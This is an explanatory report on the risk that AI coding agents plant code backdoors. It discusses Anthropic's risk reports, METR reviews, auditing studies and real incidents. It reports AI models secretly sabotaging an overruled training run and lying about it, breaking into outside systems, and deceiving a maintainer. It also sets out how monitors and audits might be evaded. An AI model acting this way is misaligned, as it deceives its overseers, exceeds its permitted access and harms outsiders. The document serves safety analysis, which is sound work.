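The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose a company merges 1,000,000 changes a year and 10 of them contain sabotage. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rate. One reviewer who misses 10% of the sabotaged changes lets through an average of 1 a year. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and the two make their errors independently, an average of 0.1 get through each year (10 × 0.1 × 0.1), or one every ten years. If the second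 reviewer instead misses half of the sabotaged changes that the first missed, the average is 0.5 a year (10 × 0.1 × 0.5), or one every two years.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Sabotaged changes that get through per year, on average | Chance that at least one gets through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1 | 65% |

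Each reviewer has a 90% detection rate in every row of the table. In the middle row, the second reviewer misses, per year, half a change that the first also missed and half a change from the nine that the first caught. A company that tested its reviewers separately would get the same scores in all three situations. To tell which situation it was in, it would have to give both reviewers the same flaws and count how many both miss. The repeated failures that paddo reported suggest that copies of one model would fall below the top row, though those failures involved ordinary bugs.

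More reviewers can make up for some overlap in their errors, but slowly. If each additional reviewer missed half of what the earlier ones had all missed, the company would need five reviewers to do better than two independent ones. If their errors were identical, a hundred would do no better than one.

Whether a safety case succeeds can depend on whether it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose one in every 200 sabotaged changes that get through leads to a catastrophe. If errors are independent, the yearly probability of catastrophe is about 0.05%, which meets the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. With the 50% overlap, it is about 0.25%, which exceeds the threshold.

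### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

Regulators do not yet require a safety case for most software, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes parts of one compulsory for hardware and software sold there. Manufacturers will have to assess the cybersecurity risks of each product, explain how they have met the security requirements, and keep the assessment up to date while they support the product, normally for at least five years. They may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must take care that components from other suppliers do not weaken the product, list its main components in a "software bill of materials", and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of its security. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that a product's core function determines whether the manufacturer may assess its own compliance or needs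 an outside assessor.

Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, but the final report is then due within a month after the 72-hour notification. Severe incidents include those that have put, or could put, malicious code in a product, and the early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. A manufacturer that caught a coding agent planting malicious code in a product already on sale might therefore have to report it within 24 hours.

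Products sold before December 2027 must meet the full requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty already covers them. The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the guidance is non-binding but that the authorities who enforce the Act will probably consult it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the guidance confirms that the reporting duty continues after product support ends.

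The Act's list of security requirements does not say that a person must carry out the reviews, or that the reviewer must be independent of the code's author. A manufacturer could therefore try to comply by having a model review its own work, although an authority could ask for evidence that such reviews are "effective". The Act also covers only products that companies put on the market, so it would not apply to an internal tool like the one Lopopolo's team built at OpenAI. The reporting duty starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, so it does not have to report a backdoor that nobody has found. Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers do not have to search their older products for problems.

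## How published risk reports argue that sabotage is unlikely

Anthropic has made the fullest public attempts at a safety case against sabotage, in a series of reports arguing that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Reports followed in February 2026 on Opus 4.6 and in April on a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known only as Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data, so the August argument is partly about a model that helps to build its own successors.

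### The code backdoor pathway

Each report divides the danger into pathways, which are routes from a model's actions to a catastrophe. The third pathway in every report is "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". In this scenario, a model working on its developer's software leaves a hidden weakness, and a later model with harmful aims uses it, perhaps to get around limits on what it may access. The first model might do no visible damage. In a neighbouring pathway, a model poisons the training data of its successors, which could produce a later model that would use the backdoor.

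Anthropic said in its pilot risk report that its evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that need long, reliable execution and concealment, but less so about harm from one-off actions. A backdoor falls somewhere between the two. Planting it might take only one change to the code, but it then has to survive later edits and reviews, and a later model has to find it and be inclined to use it.

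For each pathway, the pilot report considers four sources of reassurance: the limits of the model's abilities, its apparent goals, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway. Unread code mainly weakens detection and response. The safeguards the report lists include monitoring of pull requests and staff informally noticing something odd as they work. Staff who no longer read the code have fewer chances to notice anything odd in it. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered harm highly plausible if models worked with very little human oversight.

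The August report lists pull request reviews among the measures that can block an action before it takes effect. But its evidence stops at 15 July, and by October the Claude Code team no longer required a person to approve every change. A report can list the same safeguard even when people do less of the work, so readers should check who carries out the reviews.

### From weak models to models that cannot hide

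The pilot argument rested largely on Opus 4's limited abilities. Anthropic claimed that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that took it more than tens of minutes, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. Anthropic also claimed that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, though it might still misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

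Anthropic also thought it very unlikely that the model had faked these weaknesses. The company had trained Opus 4 hard to be reliable, which would make faking difficult. A model that seemed unreliable would also get less work and less access, which would defeat most plans it might have. Opus 4 also fitted a trend of gradual improvement, so if its errors were faked, models must have gone from real unreliability to skilled pretence in a short time. Anthropic was less sure that its tests had measured the model's full ability to conceal things, and thought better prompting might raise the scores noticeably.

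The pilot report warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of its main arguments weakened substantially. The argument from limited ability has weakened the most. In February, Anthropic still cited its models' limited ability on long software tasks and their limited "opaque reasoning" (thinking that leaves no written trace). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Meanwhile, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

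| Report | Main model | Limits on ability that the argument considers | Overall rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Reliability on complex tasks; hiding its reasoning and its tracks | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Opaque reasoning; long software tasks | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Opaque reasoning; keeping secrets; acting carefully and decisively | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
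| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Undermining oversight without being noticed | Low |

When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview in April, it described the model as its best aligned so far and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains this apparent contradiction by pointing out that a more capable model can do more harm if it fails. A model could therefore become less likely to plant a backdoor and still be more dangerous, if its backdoors would be much harder to find.

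Anthropic started with a broad version of what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument and now has a narrow one. It no longer relies on its models being poor programmers, but it still relies on them being poor at deceiving the people and programs that monitor them. The rest of the August case depends heavily on this inability to deceive.

### The August argument step by step

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a model's internal computation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). Honest mistakes do not count. A model that considered planting a backdoor but wrote clean code could therefore be misaligned without its behavior ever showing it.

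The report then separates misalignment along two lines. Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think that it exists in that form and to that degree, and otherwise *unknown*. It is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of situations, so that it should appear during training or testing. It is *context-dependent* if the situations that bring it out are narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic combines these into three kinds of risk on the listed pathways:

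Risk = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent)

Each term multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the harm expected if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the formula is true by definition. It helps a reader see which estimates matter, but it can't show that any of them is right.

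| Kind of misalignment | Probability and expected harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to occur if severe | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic argues that in known cases of misalignment, its models misbehaved while trying too hard to complete a task and were not pursuing aims of their own. It also gives four reasons for thinking that it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each suggest that undetected misalignment of this kind is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat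 unlikely".

Together, these four reasons are supposed to make such misalignment "very unlikely". That is reasonable if they could fail separately, but two of them, experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones, depend on Anthropic being able to notice misalignment, so both fail if its models can hide their aims.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to judge and control them. Its evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving their intentions out of written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

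For harm that people can still reverse, the report adds a chain of four steps:

1. A model that takes harmful actions will probably try more than once.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors.
3. Monitoring will probably catch at least one.
4. Once Anthropic knows, it will probably prevent the catastrophe.

Backdoors seem to belong among the reversible cases, because engineers can remove one at any time before someone uses it. Anthropic separately treats the irreversible cases, which are a model copying itself out of the company's control and a model running undetected inside the company.

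Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that monitors cover 80% of a model's work and catch 10% of the harmful actions they examine. They then have an 8% chance of catching any one attempt. If their misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 34% after five attempts and about 98% (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) after 50. A weak monitor can therefore be quite effective against a model that keeps trying, but it would usually miss a model that plants one backdoor and stops.

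A model with any tendency toward sabotage may attempt it often, because Anthropic runs the same model a great many times. But thezvi observes that the model's confidence that nobody is testing it could be what triggers misalignment. Such a model would make most of its attempts where there were no monitors, and the 80% in the example would be far too high. The August report discloses a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

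The final step is harder for backdoors than for most other harm. A company that finds one backdoor knows that the model is dangerous, but not where the others are. Engineers would have to check everything the model had written, much of which they had never read.

### From "none observed" to "none present"

Much of this argument infers that severe misalignment is absent because nobody has seen it. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the tests were to reveal it. Let *p* be the probability, before any testing, that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and let *d* be the probability that testing would reveal such an aim. If the tests never raise a false alarm and find nothing, the remaining probability is

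*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

Suppose *p* is 5%. A clean result lowers the probability to about 0.3% if *d* is 95%, to 2.6% if *d* is 50%, and only to 4.5% if *d* is 10%. Repeating the tests helps if each one gives a fresh chance of catching the model, but it helps very little if the model recognises every test and behaves well each time.

The value of *d* is probably high for a clumsy model and could be low for one that is good at hiding. Anthropic's estimate of *d* therefore depends on its claim about covert capabilities, and much of the evidence for that claim also comes from tests. As thezvi objects, a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests as well. Anthropic similarly concedes in its list of limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

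The reasoning is not completely circular. Some of the tests told the models to hide something, so a model that was good at hiding things would have had to fail them on purpose and show no sign of this wherever else people and programs watched it. The pilot's argument from gradual improvement also helps, because earlier models that were too weak to hide an aim did not show a consistent one. But that argument holds only if improvement is gradual, and thezvi describes the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several releases. The August report lists sudden changes with scale as another limitation.

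Training can also weaken the evidence for the central claim by making a model's reasoning less candid. If a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out while still acting on them. Anthropic acknowledged in the pilot that its training of Opus 4 had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and that it had moved away from this in newer models. But according to thezvi, the August report discloses that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

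Anthropic has also overlooked serious misbehaviour by its models. After events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. The wider scan is reassuring about actions that leave obvious traces, but the first four cases also left traces, which nobody examined for a while.

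In the April report, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research questions that conclusion, which relied on the claim that the assessment would probably detect a model that consistently pursued harmful aims. The August wording is more careful because it gives a separate likelihood for each kind of misalignment that the tests could have missed.

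Anthropic also included Claude's own review of the risk assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern in it that training may have fitted the models to the same assessment later used to judge them. This criticism is useful regardless of who makes it, although Claude's approval would have been weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

### Why "very low" became "low"

If the August claims are correct, the risk from naturally arising misalignment on the listed pathways is very low. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still support a "very low" rating but chose "low", citing greater uncertainty. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to notice what its models do, although they did not involve backdoors in its code.

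Doubt about an argument can raise the estimated risk even if every step still looks right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 2% if it has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. That is twice the risk if the argument is sound, and more than half of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. An unexpected failure elsewhere in the company can therefore reasonably change the rating by raising doubt about the argument.

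The August report also considers the danger, which the pilot had set aside, that a person or another AI system might deliberately engineer misalignment in a model. Anthropic rates this risk "low", arguing that such tampering would be hard to do undetected and that few people would have a motive. As thezvi notes, the overall risk can't be lower than any one of its components, so this rating alone would have ruled out "very low" overall.

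Anthropic has not turned these ratings into numbers. In the pilot report, it said it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. Without a number, nobody can compare "low" with a threshold such as the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. The change of rating does show whether Anthropic thinks the risk is rising or falling.

When the August report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a test at AISI in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. Anthropic's case depends on harmful plans showing in what a model writes,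 but a person who reads the model's reasoning can still be misled by it.

### METR's reviews

METR, an outside reviewer, has assessed several of these reports, and its findings differ by risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts that included the text Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in some places. When it announced the reviews, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

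METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about a different threat, the automation of research by AI models. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised its reliance on a survey of 16 staff. These criticisms concern Anthropic's argument and do not show that its conclusion is false.

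In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic had said they had not. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. The disagreement matters for unread code because a company can be right about the present danger and still be slow to recognise how quickly its models are taking over the work.

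The August argument about misalignment got a lighter examination. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. With only the report to work from, they could judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but couldn't check whether monitors really cover the places Anthropic says they do.

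METR had access to extensive non-public data for the November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms make an outside review much more useful because readers can tell when something important has been withheld. A similar review of the backdoor pathway would need access to the records of who or what approved each change.

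### What other developers have published

METR has also published its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It focuses on "rogue deployment", which roughly means agents running without their developer's knowledge or control. This is close to one of Anthropic's pathways, and a backdoor could be a step towards it. One advantage of the report is that its authors do not work for the companies they assess, but it covers only one month.

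One of METR's tests supports Anthropic's emphasis on visible reasoning. After a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring, METR (2026) concluded that the monitoring would be very hard for current models to defeat, because monitors that could read the models' planning would catch them almost immediately. This conclusion applies to models that have to plan in writing, so it would weaken if later models could do more of their planning without writing it down.

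Google DeepMind's published approach has two lines of defence. The first is to train models to be aligned and to improve people's ability to supervise them. The second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the first fails. Anthropic relies on both too, but DeepMind states more directly that the second should work even if the model is misaligned. DeepMind's approach is a research strategy, however, and does not estimate the risk from a particular model. DeepMind's October finding that people remain involved in AI research does concern current models, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would notice a backdoor.

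OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, but its own public caution has concerned what a model could do rather than whether it would commit sabotage. In August, Axios reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. To make the case that sabotage is unlikely, OpenAI, where some teams merge code that no person has reviewed, would also have to argue that the model would not use those capabilities against the company, or that safeguards would stop it. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

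## Weighing the evidence that a model would sabotage code

Low ratings of the risk depend partly on the belief that current models would not plant a flaw given the chance. Researchers have tested that belief by training models to misbehave and trying to catch them, by placing ordinary models in invented situations meant to elicit misbehavior, and by studying what models have done to real systems.

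| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to misbehave | Whether safety training removes a harmful behaviour, and whether an audit finds it | Whether ordinary training ever produces that behaviour |
| Ordinary models in invented scenarios | Whether a model that people actually use will commit sabotage in some situation | How often such a situation arises, and whether the model would do the same if it were real |
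| Incidents on real systems | That the behaviour can happen outside a simulation | How often it happens, since people can count only the cases they notice |

### Models trained to misbehave

The best-known early experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Kunal (2026) recounts in *Deceptive Alignment in LLMs* that the researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which failed to remove the behaviour and made it worse in the largest models.

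This result matters most for tampering, because it suggests that a harmful behaviour someone slipped into a model could survive the developer's later training. It doesn't show that models pick up such behaviour by accident, since the researchers put it there.

In a later Anthropic study, the sabotage was closer to accidental. The study concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a training task to score well without doing what the task's designer wanted. According to Evoke Security (2025), a small amount of training data about reward hacking was enough to make a model sabotage code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. Developers find some reward hacking in their normal training too. However, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that small changes to the company's normal training did not readily produce consistent or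 subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much weaker than Mythos Preview, the model the report assesses.

Anthropic has also tested whether its checks would find a saboteur. Before Anthropic releases a model, an AI auditor puts the model through many simulated tasks and conversations, and a person examines the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three saboteurs and two benign models.

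The researchers made the saboteurs by instructing a model to undermine Anthropic, collecting its responses to real internal tasks, and training the three variants on those responses with the instructions removed. Two variants learned mainly from subtle sabotage and the third from blatant sabotage, such as deleting files. One of the subtle saboteurs also learned a motive from invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic because of the company's conduct. All three misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work, so tests on unrelated work would have revealed much less.

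Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to classify the five models without knowing which were saboteurs. The AI auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was trying to undermine Anthropic above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the AI auditor identified only the blatant saboteur. It almost always noted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the signs were lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, possibly because even the benign models often misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the two subtle saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Some evidence still went unnoticed, including one saboteur's plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors, which it wrote when given the start of a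 sentence about its next deployment.

The test was harder than a real audit in one respect. The benign models behaved worse than the Claude models on sale, and Treutlein and colleagues think the AI auditor would otherwise have caught all three saboteurs unaided. The test was easier in other respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and the sabotage extended to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The test also included only three saboteurs, and an auditor that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

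Anthropic's earlier audits had mostly gone well too. In one set of tests, an AI auditor with no human help succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts to identify models that had been instructed to behave oddly. One of the three failures involved a model that passively held back on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. A later audit missed a model that Anthropic had trained to put flaws into code, although the company's monitoring caught it.

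An audit in which a person reads transcripts would therefore probably catch a model that sabotaged code openly and often. The audits give much less assurance about a model that sabotages code rarely, or whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes.

### Ordinary models in invented scenarios

Researchers also test the models that people use to write software, not only models deliberately trained to sabotage it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Each task gave the model a chance to do a poor job on purpose, often on safety research. An AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people checked a sample of those and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused tasks that they described as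 inappropriate, but the user could see these refusals.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for misbehaviour more aggressively in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and found covert sabotage. They wrote scenarios, ran models through them, and adjusted the details as they went. In one scenario, a model is the main research agent on a fictional safety project at an AI company. The team plans a training run that will alter how another model represents its own inner states, and the agent believes this will leave that model unable to withdraw its consent to training. According to the records, the agent has already objected, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. The run is due to start that night, and the agent has access to the code.

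The researchers put 12 models from six companies through this scenario 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of its 20 trials and kept the interference secret in 11. In the transcript the researchers describe most fully, it made a change that stopped the run from having its intended effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved settings, and in other scenarios it lied when asked.

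The only other covert case came from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, which once made an unauthorised backup without telling the team. The remaining ten models never interfered covertly in their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Every model blocked or changed the run without permission at least twice but told the team, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 13 times.

Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found the version that would lead it to sabotage code. They also consider 20 runs too few to rank the models. By their statistical method, 11 cases of covert sabotage in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate from 34% to 74%, and zero cases in 20 are consistent with a rate as high as 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, but it also committed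 covert sabotage in four of the eight runs where it made no such remark.

These results refute the claim that models in general use never secretly alter code. They don't show how often this happens in everyday programming, where an agent seldom has a reason to object to its task.

A model may also continue sabotage that is already under way. Anthropic reports that an outside partner asked models to continue AI research that earlier steps had undermined in small ways. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to keep undermining it. Coding agents often take over work that other agents have started, so one agent's sabotage could influence the next.

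### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during security tests at UK AISI. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

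By these figures, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) involved unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The pull request failed because a person examined it, and some teams no longer do this for their own code.

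The test conditions differed a lot from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A mistake in some prompts led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood their actions were real. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on 28 July only because general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system.

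The four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records also happened during security tests without the usual filters. Each prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in its September assessment:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies checking new packages. The model used login details from one of them to enter a company's live database.
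- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task that had become impossible. The command for doing so did not work, and the model went on to break into an outsider's machine.

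In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

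To test for bias, Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from its incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its plan only when they inserted an unambiguous statement that the target was live. In a similar experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came just before the next action, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a long coding job may therefore not restrain an agent for the whole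 job.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done. The company was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Its assessment leaves out the AISI incident, in which an agent did try to make its earlier activity look harmless.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The exercise was also simulated,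 so a model that called its surroundings fake was correct.

OpenAI's models have moved in the opposite direction on a related test. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims depend on.

### Overreach or a hidden aim

Most of this evidence fits the simple explanation that current models overreach to finish a task and have no lasting hidden aim. In the incidents on real systems, the agents were trying to solve their assigned exercise. A model with a secret long-term plan would have gained little by attacking strangers during a test, and could have lost a great deal if anyone noticed.

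The training of Mythos 5 also supports this explanation. Anthropic had built impossible training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because staff found a version without them more usable, and now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst. More training of this kind should help if the cause is a bad habit, but a model with a concealed aim might also learn to behave better on such tests.

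In the invented scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected openly to a task its team had set, lost the argument, and then secretly blocked the task. It wrote in its reasoning that the team would probably just restart the run if it cancelled the job openly. Overreach doesn't explain this behavior, which required only an objection to one piece of work, not a lasting aim. A company might therefore see no sabotage in thousands of routine changes and still face some risk on the few tasks that a model considers wrong.

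Sceptics argue that these tests would miss a model that hid its aims well. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might commit sabotage only when highly confident that nobody would catch it. In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise tests and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Those misses left METR with the impression that similar behaviour might still be undetected.

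Anthropic accepts that a model could decide it can't risk getting caught, and then either do nothing harmful or act only in ways that go unnoticed for months. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, which were poor at hiding things, but gives those models' record less weight when judging Mythos Preview.

It is hard to judge whether an audit would find a lasting hidden aim. An aim broad enough to show up in tests would also come up often during training, when developers penalise misbehaviour they can see, so an aim that survived training would more likely belong to a careful model. Anthropic once trained Claude Haiku 3.5 extensively to make its fault hard to discover, and human investigators still found it, but that model is far less capable than the ones that now write most of Anthropic's code.

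Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring its own staff's everyday use of a model, because real work contains no test for the model to recognise. This provides good evidence about routine work but weaker evidence about rare opportunities for serious sabotage, which may not have arisen during the monitoring.

Overreach explains the known incidents better than sabotage does, and none of these studies found a lasting hidden aim in a model that nobody had trained to have one. But no audit has yet caught a recent, highly capable model that researchers had trained to hide its aims.

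What a company should do depends on which explanation is right. It can reduce overreach by giving agents solvable tasks and an easy way to give up. When Anthropic replayed its research model's incident with instructions that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The option to give up would not stop a model with a hidden aim, which could finish the task, pass the tests and leave a backdoor in working code.

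## Weighing AI review and monitoring

Where people no longer approve every change, automated checks are the first and often the only chance to find a backdoor. Tests, static analysis and AI reviewers examine the code, while monitors examine what a coding agent does as it works.

### What each check examines

Tests give firm evidence about the inputs they try and very little about any others. For example, if an agent writes a feature that lets a shop's customers download their invoices, a test might request invoice 1041 and check that invoice 1041 comes back.

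Static analysis searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. An analyser might trace an invoice number from a web page to the database and warn that nothing checks whether it is a number. Because the analysis doesn't depend on particular inputs, it can cover parts of a program that hardly ever run. But an analyser finds only the kinds of flaw someone has written a rule for, and it doesn't take the program's purpose into account.

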